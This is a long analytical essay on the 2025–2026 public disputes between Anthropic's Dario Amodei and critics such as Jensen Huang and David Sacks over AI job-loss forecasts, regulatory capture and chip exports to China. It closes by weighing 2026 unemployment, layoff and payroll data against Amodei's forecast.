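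The average can also hide what happens to beginners. Suppose the original 100 accountants were 60 experienced staff and 40 juniors, and AI is best at the juniors' work. After the expansion, the business might employ 121 experienced accountants and 20 juniors. Total employment would have risen by 41%, as Huang would expect, but half of the entry-level jobs would have gone, as Amodei predicted.

A good objection to this picture is that the business needs 61 more experienced accountants, all of whom have to start as juniors, so the shortage should eventually push firms to train beginners again. But training is expensive, and a rival can hire people once they are trained, so each firm has a reason to wait for others to train them.

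Huang's distinction between tasks and purpose also works less well for beginners. At Davos in January 2026, he joked that anyone watching him and Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, would take them for typists. Automating the typing would not eliminate their jobs, according to Nvidia's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’* (2026), because typing is not their purpose. That is true of two chief executives, but typing was most of an actual typist's job. A junior analyst hired to summarize documents is there partly to do the summaries and partly to learn a profession, and her employer may not want to pay for the learning alone.

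### Other executives on the forecast

OpenAI's leaders disagreed with Amodei in June 2025 on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast. Brad Lightcap, then the company's chief operating officer, said OpenAI worked with businesses of all kinds and had seen no evidence that they were replacing entry-level workers wholesale. This was a fair criticism of anyone who thought the losses had begun, but it was weak evidence about the next five years. Altman accepted that whole categories of jobs might disappear and that this would be painful. Like Huang, though, he thought the world wanted far more code than people were writing.

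Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly sided with Huang. His wider disagreement with Amodei was about the technology. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) contrasts LeCun's view that human-level AI will need further breakthroughs with Amodei's confidence that existing methods, given more data and computing power, will provide most of the progress needed. If LeCun was right, the job forecast was at least too early, regardless of the elasticity of demand.

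The investor Mark Cuban wrote on the social network Bluesky that the country once had more than two million secretaries, as well as separate staff to take dictation, and that they were the original displaced office workers. He expected new companies built on AI to raise total employment. His example supports Huang on total employment, but it also describes office technology shrinking a large occupation that included many young women in their first jobs.

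Some executives outside the AI laboratories shared Amodei's expectations. *Jensen Huang says AI isn't likely to cause mass layoffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) notes that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had warned that AI would reduce Amazon's corporate workforce. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, so Jassy had a stake in its success, but he was also describing plans that he could carry out himself. Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, went further than Amodei that summer and said AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Ford doesn't sell AI models, so Farley's forecast is harder to dismiss as advertising, but running a carmaker gave him no special knowledge of what AI would be able to do.

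### Did Amodei want Anthropic to be the only builder?

At the Paris briefing, Huang said Amodei thought AI was too frightening and too expensive for anyone else to build. He added that Amodei believed AI was powerful enough to take everyone's job, which "explains why they should be the only company building it". Huang wanted companies to develop AI in the open, saying, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe."

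Huang cited no statement in which Amodei had said this. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that Amodei "has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI". The spokesperson added that Amodei had called for a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too, and that he stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs.

Amodei himself responded at the end of July on the *Big Technology* podcast (transcribed in Singju Post, 2025). When the host, Alex Kantrowitz, summarized Huang's criticism, Amodei called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and "bad faith distortion". He said Anthropic wanted a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices. His example was the responsible scaling policy, a published commitment to tighten safeguards as models become more capable. Anthropic issued the first one and encouraged competitors to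 follow. According to Amodei, employees elsewhere who wanted such a policy could then tell their bosses that Anthropic already had one.

Anthropic also publishes research on understanding and controlling AI models, and competitors can use it. A company that wanted to be the only one building AI would have little reason to help others build it safely. Still, Huang's claim was about what Amodei believed, and people don't state all their beliefs. In the same interview, Amodei said he had left OpenAI partly because safety work is useless under insincere leaders. He clearly thought some people were unfit to run an AI company, but that doesn't mean he thought only he was fit.

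Huang's remark about the dark room has more merit. When Kantrowitz asked why Claude was so good at writing code, Amodei replied that Anthropic doesn't discuss it externally. The company shares much of its safety research but keeps its commercial techniques secret. Huang preferred open models, which anyone can download, inspect and modify. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei called this debate a "red herring", arguing that language models are opaque even to people who have a copy. But opening a model lets outsiders test it without the developer's permission, which would answer at least part of Huang's complaint.

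Amodei was angriest at the suggestion that he was a "doomer" who wanted to slow AI down. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within the next three or four years, and he said this had taught him how much harm delay can do. He said he warned about the risks so that the industry would not have to slow down. He was also more open about how he might be wrong than when he made the job forecast. He gave a 20 or 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years, in which case everything he was saying would look "totally silly".

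OpenAI also sided with Huang on motive. A spokesperson told Big Technology that the benefits of AI should not be reserved for people who call it "too risky for anyone but themselves" to build. OpenAI was Anthropic's closest competitor, so its agreement adds little independent support. Nvidia accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source".

Amodei replied that his critics were "far more financially invested in the success of the technology than I am". Nvidia was worth $4 trillion that summer and Anthropic about $60 billion, so he was right about Huang in absolute terms. But a founder whose wealth is mostly in one young company also has a large financial stake in its success.

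### What Nvidia stood to gain

Huang told Axios in 2026 that scaring people away from AI was a greater danger than the technology itself, and that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". Frightened workers and cautious employers are bad for Nvidia's chip sales, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* asked whether he was right or "just talking his book", investors' slang for promoting what one has money in.

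Huang had a stake in what people believed about the forecast, but much less of a stake in whether it was false. If employers did replace half of their junior office staff with AI, they would need enormous numbers of chips, and Nvidia would do very well. His reassurances therefore deserve some suspicion, but that isn't evidence for Amodei's numbers.

Huang's advice to young people also changed. In *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*, Thubron recalls that Huang repeatedly said in 2024 that programming would matter less because of AI and that children should focus on fields such as biology, manufacturing or farming. By spring 2026, according to Ma, he was warning that it would be "hurtful" to talk graduates out of software engineering when the country might need more engineers than ever. The later argument is serious, because a false alarm could cause a shortage of trained people,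 but it also applies to his own earlier advice.

Huang welcomed some warnings about AI. On CNN in July 2025, he said it was helpful for "amazing people like Geoff Hinton" to remind everyone how powerful AI is, and he called for global safety standards. Unlike Hinton, Anthropic was promoting a chip policy in Washington.

### The dispute over chips for China

Nvidia and Anthropic were already quarrelling when Amodei made the job forecast. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the "Diffusion Rule", which was due to take effect on 15 May. It sorted countries into three tiers: close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits, and adversaries such as China faced strict controls.

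Anthropic wanted parts of the rule tightened. A buyer in the middle tier could get the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published on 30 April, argued that smugglers could place many orders just under this limit, and asked the government to lower it and spend more on enforcement. It also proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centers buy more chips through government agreements.

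Anthropic argued that a country stuck with old chips falls further behind as new ones improve. It said that with computing power doubling every two years, training costs on older chips could be ten times higher by 2027. At that rate alone, the older chips would have to be between six and seven years old to produce a tenfold gap, so the estimate assumes either very old hardware or other savings from new chips.

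The post also said that smugglers had hidden processors in fake pregnancy bellies and packed them with live lobsters. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, reports that Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Thubron points out that Chinese customs had documented both kinds of smuggling. Two odd cases don't show how common smuggling was, but Nvidia was wrong to treat them as made up.

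Nvidia made its accusation almost four weeks before the job forecast. When Huang accused Amodei in Paris of wanting the industry for himself, he was therefore continuing an argument about chip sales, and he would probably have distrusted Amodei's motives whatever Amodei had said about jobs.

Huang gave reasons for selling chips to China that went beyond Nvidia's revenue. He told CNN that about half of the world's AI developers were Chinese and that America would lead if they built on American technology. He argued that bans would push China to make its own chips, just as Chinese limits on rare earth minerals had pushed American companies to find other supplies. He saw little military risk because he thought China's army already had plenty of computing power and would not rely on equipment that Washington could cut off. This is only partly reassuring, because chips already in China would keep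 working even if Washington stopped future deliveries.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It competes with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and fewer chips for them would mean weaker competition for Claude. This doesn't make the security argument wrong, but when Anthropic said national security is "bigger than the interest of any single company", it didn't mention that its own interest favored the same policy.

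Nvidia won most of the political battles. The Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before it took effect, and later allowed sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. In January 2026, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration eased the rules for the more powerful H200. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

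By then Amodei was criticizing one of his own backers. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) notes that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced plans two months earlier to invest up to $15 billion between them in Anthropic. Nvidia also supplied Anthropic with chips. Someone thinking only of Anthropic's commercial interests would probably not have risked insulting an important supplier and investor, so the remark is some evidence that Amodei believed what he said about China.

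Huang had promised that lifting the bans on chip exports would bring China back to relying on Nvidia, but it didn't. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports to depend less on American technology. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Huang resigned that November, and his interim successor, Colette Kress, gave no reason for the halt. Huang may still have been right that the original bans spurred China to build its own industry.

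## Sacks's charge of fear-mongering for regulatory capture

Huang had accused Amodei of wanting the AI industry for himself. Sacks, a government official, made a more specific accusation. On 14 October 2025, the day after Clark published his essay, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the post the same day.

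In those two sentences, Sacks accuses Anthropic's leaders of exaggerating the danger, of doing so to get laws that would favour them, and of causing most of the states' action on AI. Each accusation needs its own evidence, and he offered none in the post. Over the next week, the argument shifted from these accusations to whose side Anthropic was on.

### A week of posts

Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and had "a slightly different view" in some. He said the company had supported SB 53 only because Congress was slow, and that it would have preferred a federal standard.

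Clark was just as conciliatory on X, where he offered to work with Sacks's team. He wrote that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, and that dealing with start-ups had taught it that simple rules would help everyone if small companies were exempt. He compared disclosure to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft. He also argued that light rules now would make a harsh reaction later less likely, and cited nuclear power as an industry that had suffered one.

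Medicine and aircraft are awkward examples, because governments must approve both before they can be sold. SB 53 requires AI developers to publish information, not to wait for approval, but critics of regulation expect disclosure rules to lead to approval rules. Sacks was still making this argument in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are known to Americans for their queues.

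Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, also defended Anthropic. Sacks replied that this showed "how closely they're working together to impose the Left's vision of AI regulation", as Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #138 Part 2* that Sacks had praised SB 53 only a week earlier as a candidate for a national framework.

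On 15 October Bloomberg published a column by Lee (2025), *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Sacks replied in a post that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He wrote that Anthropic's own lobbying and media strategy had been to present itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) quotes that line, and Transformer noted that the post came with a long list of Anthropic's offences against the administration.

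Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, wrote that Amodei had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and criticized the administration's handling of chip exports to China, and that Anthropic had opposed the state-law moratorium. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) added that Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president and had been noticeably absent from White House technology events. Sacks also objected to Anthropic's hiring of Biden administration officials, a complaint that MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, repeated in March 2026.

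This record is fair evidence that Anthropic's chief executive disliked the president and that the company had fought some of his policies. It has little bearing on the charge of fear-mongering, because a person's opinion of Trump doesn't determine whether they think AI is harmless or could kill everyone.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI who helped write its action plan, broadened the criticism to AI safety groups in general. Sharing one of Sacks's posts, he complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" that had long been allied with the left and was angry about its lost influence. Nolan reports that Krishnan accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

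Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, then called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He said the same of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and criticized unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", apparently meaning Elon Musk's company xAI. Hoffman disclosed that he was a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that had invested in Anthropic. Sacks ignored the investment and attacked Hoffman's politics, calling him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Musk replied in agreement.

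Sacks also restated his charge against Anthropic, writing that the real issue was its "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* took this to refer to Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium and its support for SB 53.

SB 53 is about safety protocols, but the word "woke" alludes to laws against algorithmic discrimination, which several states had passed or proposed. These laws target unfair treatment of particular groups by automated systems, for instance in hiring or lending. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* summarizes the Republican objection that such laws push developers to build diversity policies into their models, which then censor or distort what they tell users. Anthropic hadn't campaigned for those laws, but the moratorium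 it opposed would have blocked them.

### The argument behind the posts

Sacks's posts were mostly insults, but he and his allies had a serious argument, which is easier to judge with the pieces put together.

People who fear a technology ask politicians to control it, and the companies that build it are well placed to advise on how. Clark had come close to describing this himself. He wrote that the "best shot" was to tell far more people what AI developers were worried about, ask how they felt, and "compose some policy solution out of it". Sacks could easily see that as a plan to make the public want regulation and then help provide it.

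Clark's essay would be unusual as lobbying, though. He mentions no bill, and he asks AI developers to spend less time persuading people of their own theories of disaster and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders, who might want rules that Anthropic would strongly oppose.

While Congress passes nothing, that demand goes to the states. StationLM's *Replay 2025*, a summary of an interview Sacks gave in November, reports more than 1,200 state AI bills. Most state bills fail, but a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so one strict law in a large state can set the standard for the country. Krishnan made this complaint about California, and Amodei partly confirmed it when he said Anthropic had backed a California bill because most leading American AI companies have their headquarters there.

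Large companies can absorb the cost of such laws. Suppose 20 states each pass a law that costs a developer $100,000 a year in legal work, testing and paperwork. The total of $2 million would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $5 million. The start-up might give up training its own model and rent one from a large company instead, which could turn it from Anthropic's competitor into its customer.

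The last part of Sacks's argument is that the United States will lose ground to China if American start-ups slow down to comply with state laws and Chinese companies don't, even if the laws are all well meant. At a conference in San Francisco that week, he called China the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise "to basically beat us in AI".

Anthropic's leaders could truly fear AI and still profit from rules that others find harder to follow. But Sacks called the warnings "fear-mongering" and described them as part of a "strategy", which made his case depend on motive. His critics spent much of the week defending Clark's sincerity instead of arguing about the cost of state laws.

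Sacks also overstated Anthropic's role. About 1,000 state bills already existed before Amodei wrote against the moratorium in June and before Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September. As far as Mowshowitz could remember, SB 53 was the only state bill Anthropic had endorsed outright. In 2024 it sought to weaken SB 1047, a stricter California bill, considerably, and even then gave it only mild support. Anthropic did help defend the states' freedom to pass laws, and Sacks could reasonably have blamed it for that, but calling it "principally responsible" went much further.

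In November, Sacks tried to support the first step of his argument, that the warnings lead to public fear. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a post in which Sacks blamed American distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion in spending on AI's existential risks to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with money and time. The largest was Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States.

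The poll doesn't show that donors caused the large gap between the two countries, which also differ in their economies, their press and how freely people criticize official policy. Worry about AI is also common outside the United States. Transformer mentions a Pew survey across 25 countries in which more people were concerned than excited about AI. Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, so it includes technical research that few voters will hear about.

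An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential as well as "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which were not the dangers the billionaires talked about. Adelstein's point defends the donors better than it defends Anthropic, because Amodei had been warning about job loss since May.

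### Amodei's statement of 21 October

A week after the first post, Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies but did not name Sacks or Clark.

Amodei gave the most space to the charge that Anthropic was an opponent of the administration. The Department of War had awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement in July. Anthropic was offering Claude to the whole federal government for $1, and Claude was running on classified networks. The company had praised the AI Action Plan, supported Trump's efforts to expand energy supply, and sent executives to White House events on health care and education. Amodei had also had "a good conversation" with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. This is good evidence that the company worked with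 the government, but little evidence of what Amodei thought of the president. He didn't mention the "feudal warlord" remark or his support for Harris.

He wrote that Anthropic, like every major AI company, had hired people from both parties, and that former senior Trump officials sat on its advisory council. He gave no numbers, and nothing in his answer would have changed the mind of someone who believed that Biden's former staff ran Anthropic's policy work.

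Amodei described the moratorium as "a single proposed amendment" in Trump's budget bill, said Anthropic and many others had "respectfully disagreed" with it, and cited the Senate's 99–1 vote. This wording understates the dispute, because the White House had badly wanted the provision. Anthropic also disagreed with the administration about chip exports. Further down, Amodei wrote that the real danger to America's lead was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips". He credited this view to two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, and didn't mention that he was criticizing the administration's policy.

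Amodei's best answer to Sacks's argument about China was that Anthropic had stopped selling its services to Chinese-controlled companies, giving up revenue to do so. If Sacks's main concern was beating China, he had to explain why a disclosure law for a few large American companies was worse than selling China advanced chips.

Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. This directly responds to the claim that Anthropic wanted to bury small rivals in paperwork, but only for SB 53, not for the other state bills that the moratorium would have stopped.

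He also argued that hurting start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. The argument is weaker than it looks because start-ups that train their own models, or build on free models that anyone can download, are competitors or lost sales. Sacks and his allies cared a great deal about these start-ups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in start-ups, advertised its November interview, *David Sacks* (2025), as an exposé of the "regulatory capture playbook" and an explanation of why open source is "America's secret weapon".

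In the section on political bias, Amodei answered a slightly different charge from the one Sacks had made. He cited a January study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Anthropic's main model at the time less biased than those of most major competitors. He also cited a Stanford study of how users perceive bias, in which many other companies' models were rated more slanted than Anthropic's. These are reasonable replies to the claim that Claude is woke. But Sacks had accused Anthropic of using state laws to bring in "Woke AI", and a test of Claude's answers can't show what the company wanted from legislators. A more relevant reply would have been that SB 53 contains nothing about political opinions or discrimination.

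Amodei's largest omission was the charge of fear-mongering, which had started the quarrel. He also didn't mention jobs, unemployment or Clark's essay. He wrote that Anthropic believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" and that the stakes were too great to do otherwise, but he didn't say what the risks were or why he believed in them.

### Why he dwelt on agreement

404 Media thought Amodei was motivated by money and fear. It said he "directly grovels to Trump" and had written to reassure investors who were watching a White House official attack the company. Axios was gentler but also described political pressure. It said AI companies had "a lot to lose" if they fell out with the administration, from contracts to influence over policy, and that the quarrel was forcing Anthropic into damage control. It added that Anthropic had kept its existing positions.

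Amodei may have had a less embarrassing reason for replying with a list of contracts and meetings. Sacks's later posts were about loyalty, and such a list is a sensible answer to someone who calls a company a foe of the government. A charge of fear-mongering is also hard to rebut. If Amodei had spent a page explaining why AI might put millions of people out of work, Sacks could have quoted it as more fear-mongering.

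Even so, the attack seems to have changed what Amodei emphasized when he was speaking to Washington, but not what he was willing to say elsewhere. He had a large audience and an obvious occasion to explain why his company kept warning people about its own product. He used it to show how much he agreed with the people who were angry about the warnings. He didn't take anything back, and he repeated the job forecast on television a few weeks later.

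Amodei went far to find common ground. He quoted Vice President JD Vance, whose speech in Paris had anticipated Sacks's argument by eight months. Vance had recently said that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and that the country should maximize the good and minimize the bad. Amodei wrote that this "perfectly captures our view". Almost anyone, including Sacks, could agree with Vance's remark.

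### Sincere, self-serving or both

Many people who knew Clark's circle found the charge of deliberate scaremongering absurd. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon wrote that it was "obvious they are sincere". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, argued that nobody would publish an essay that sounded so odd to ordinary people without believing it. His argument is reasonable, because a company that only wanted a favourable law would probably have chosen a more conventional spokesman than one who compares AI to a pile of clothes coming to life in the dark.

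Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reached the same view from outside the safety movement. After many years of weighing corporate claims, he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He thought the real disagreement was about the technology. AI systems could do impressive scientific work and still fail at simple tasks, which Sacks took to suggest that progress would be steady, the market would be competitive and humans would supervise AI for a long time. Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself, which would make that period short.

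But Anthropic can be sincere and still deserve criticism. Albergotti also reported the views of Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks AI could be catastrophic. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were worried, but called the company hypocritical for building AI anyway, which he argued lets everybody else feel free to build it too. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was debating Shapira, had more faith in Anthropic but said it would be better if no company were moving towards superintelligence. Both objected that Anthropic acted as though the danger were smaller than it said, and neither thought it had exaggerated the danger.

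404 Media partly agreed with Sacks. It wrote that many of the industry's loudest critics would agree that talk of frightening AI is self-serving, because it makes the companies look powerful and valuable, and that some would also agree that incumbents use it to shape regulation. But it didn't think Sacks and Musk were the right people to say so, because they had found "a much better way" to influence the rules by working for the president. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* made the same complaint about Sacks. Both are fair comments on Sacks, but they don't rebut his charge against Anthropic, because two parties can each be trying to capture the same regulator.

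Axios suggested that Anthropic's campaign for regulation might help it recruit researchers who care about safety, even while it hurt the company in Washington. Skilled AI researchers were scarce and expensive, so this advantage could have been worth a lot, but Sacks never mentioned it as a motive.

Krishnan eventually started a more useful discussion than Sacks did. In a longer post, he said that AI safety groups employed smart people, many of them his friends, but lacked "epistemic humility" and hired from too narrow a range of opinion. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%, why Open Philanthropy and similar organizations funded most of the forecasters, and how often these groups talked to people who use AI at work. He also imagined someone in 1997 studying whether Google's search method would help terrorists make biological weapons, and stopping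 search engines as a result.

Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed with much of this but conceded several points. He thought parts of the safety movement had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom, and that forecasting had drawn on too few kinds of expertise. He also acknowledged that safety groups had lobbied and had real influence on the Biden administration, and he had some sympathy with critics who thought these groups had been too quick to oppose open models.

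Mowshowitz conceded less. He replied that other funders had shown no interest in paying for forecasts, and that Open Philanthropy had given $863,143 to a project by Arvind Narayanan, one of the sceptics Krishnan wanted safety groups to listen to. He also said that almost nobody had raised such an alarm about search engines in the 1990s, whereas many people had worried about advanced AI long before it existed. That difference is real, though early worry doesn't prove danger. He did fault Anthropic for sometimes annoying the White House without advancing good policy, and for being too timid at other times.

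By then some people were asking whether the two sides should make a deal. Anton Leicht, a policy writer, and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, proposed that safety advocates accept broad limits on state AI laws in return for federal rules on the most advanced models. They thought the advocates' position would weaken as child safety and jobs came to dominate the politics of AI and the industry spent heavily on elections. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, disagreed. He wrote that a ban on state laws had failed to get even 50 votes in the Senate and that voters wanted regulation, so safety advocates should offer to give up state rules only on the specific risks that a federal law would cover. Transformer's main funder was Open Philanthropy, so Sacks was unlikely to see Hashim as neutral. Mowshowitz liked compromise in principle but doubted that the administration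 would offer real regulation, or enforce it if it did.

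## Is the job forecast coming true?

The job forecast's window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Amodei said "could", so no outcome can strictly prove him wrong. A test therefore has to treat the forecast as a claim that both the job losses and unemployment of at least 10% will happen by May 2030.

The fastest version of the forecast has already proved wrong. Unemployment was 4.3% in May 2026, a year after the interview, and 4.0% in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which compiles official figures. The slower versions could still come true. So far, total unemployment counts against Amodei's forecast, though the evidence on entry-level workers partly supports it.

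### How far unemployment would have to rise

The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put it at 170.7 million people in October 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that it shrank by about 178,000 in November, which leaves about 170.5 million. The labour force was close to this size when Amodei spoke, so the forecast still implies about 10.2 million more unemployed people than in November if unemployment rises from 4.0% to 10%, and 27.3 million more if it rises to 20%.

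After November 2026, the forecast window has 42 months left. If the labour force stays the same size, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 240,000 a month to reach 10% by May 2030, or by about 650,000 to reach 20%. A rise to 10% would be comparable to the Great Recession, when unemployment doubled from 5% to 10%. The United States hasn't had 20% unemployment since the 1930s.

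The 4.0% rate makes the job market look healthier than it is. Rainey noted that the rate fell in November because people left the labour force. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Summary Table A* (2026) shows the same pattern over a full year. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of unemployed people fell by about half a million, but so did the number of people with jobs. Malay Mail (2026) pointed out in May that the government's two surveys gave conflicting results on employment. Employers reported a record number of jobs, while households reported 1.37 million fewer people in work than at the start of the year. The bureau updates its population estimates every January, which may account for some of that drop.

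AI could in principle have caused some of these departures from the labour force, but there are too few to make the forecast correct. The share of adults in the labour force fell from 62.5% to 61.8% in the year to November 2026. Without that fall, the labour force would have about 1.9 million more people. Even if all of them were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 5.1%.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

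Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The total equals about 2% of the additional people who would have to be unemployed for the unemployment rate to reach 10%.

The count leaves out most of the ways Amodei expected jobs to disappear. As Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, it includes a cut only if a company announced layoffs and named AI as the reason. It misses hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Layoff counts also can't include graduates who never get hired.

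The count can also be too high, because a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, keeps a similar tally. It recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace people did not fall that much in five months, so the tally must depend heavily on which companies are cutting and what reasons they give. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, also argued that companies may be spending the money for a job on AI even when AI isn't doing the work. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centers can truthfully cite AI even if no software has replaced anyone.

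Goldman tries to avoid these problems by using its own model to estimate AI's net effect on employment in the industries it affects. As of June 2026, Goldman estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month. Another 42 months at that rate would eliminate about 460,000 jobs, or 0.3% of the labour force. The monthly loss would have to be more than 20 times larger for unemployment to reach 10%, assuming each lost job leaves one more person out of work.

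Goldman also estimated that construction jobs connected with data centers were 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022. This gives some support to Huang's claim that AI creates work. But the jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few would suit someone who just lost a marketing job.

### Unemployment in AI-exposed occupations

National unemployment could stay low even if AI hurt a particular group of workers. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, checked for this by comparing people in AI-exposed occupations with everyone else.

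He and Maxim Massenkoff described the method in a March 2026 study for Anthropic. They began with a government database of the tasks in about 800 occupations. A task counted as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and people were already using Claude for it at work. Covered tasks got full weight if Claude did them alone and half weight if it only helped. Each occupation's score was the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each task takes. Computer programmers scored 75%, while cooks and lifeguards scored zero.

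Massenkoff and McCrory then used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among the 30% who scored zero. The gap between the groups had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They estimated that their test could detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate relative to the other group's, so it would detect what they called a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which the exposed group's rate doubled from 3% to 6%. It could miss a rise of less than one point, and one point of a quarter of the labour force is about 400,000 people, roughly twice Goldman's count of AI layoffs.

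McCrory repeated the exercise with newer data in July 2026 and still found no relative rise in unemployment. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said he didn't expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now". He pointed out that there was no occupation in the government's database for which Claude handled every task, and that complex work still needed people to direct the AI and catch its errors.

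McCrory's analysis rules out a large wave of white-collar unemployment before mid-2026. Lichtenberg concluded that the data undermined the size and timing of Amodei's scenario, but that goes too far on timing. The forecast's window had been open for only two months, and Amodei had already agreed in January that AI probably wasn't displacing workers yet. McCrory's exposure scores depend on how people use Claude, so they understate the exposure of occupations that mostly use other companies' AI. But he works for Amodei's company and had no obvious reason to understate evidence for the forecast.

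Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale examined the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the shares of the most vulnerable occupations should shrink. In an article for Brookings, they reported that the mix had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. That period ended in August 2025, only three months after Amodei spoke, so the result is better evidence against the belief that AI had already transformed employment than against his forecast.

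### The missing beginners

The best evidence for Amodei's forecast comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the August 2026 update of a Stanford study first published a year earlier. It uses data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for many American employers, and follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month is large enough to look separately at workers aged 22 to 25. The household survey includes too few workers of that age to give reliable results by occupation.

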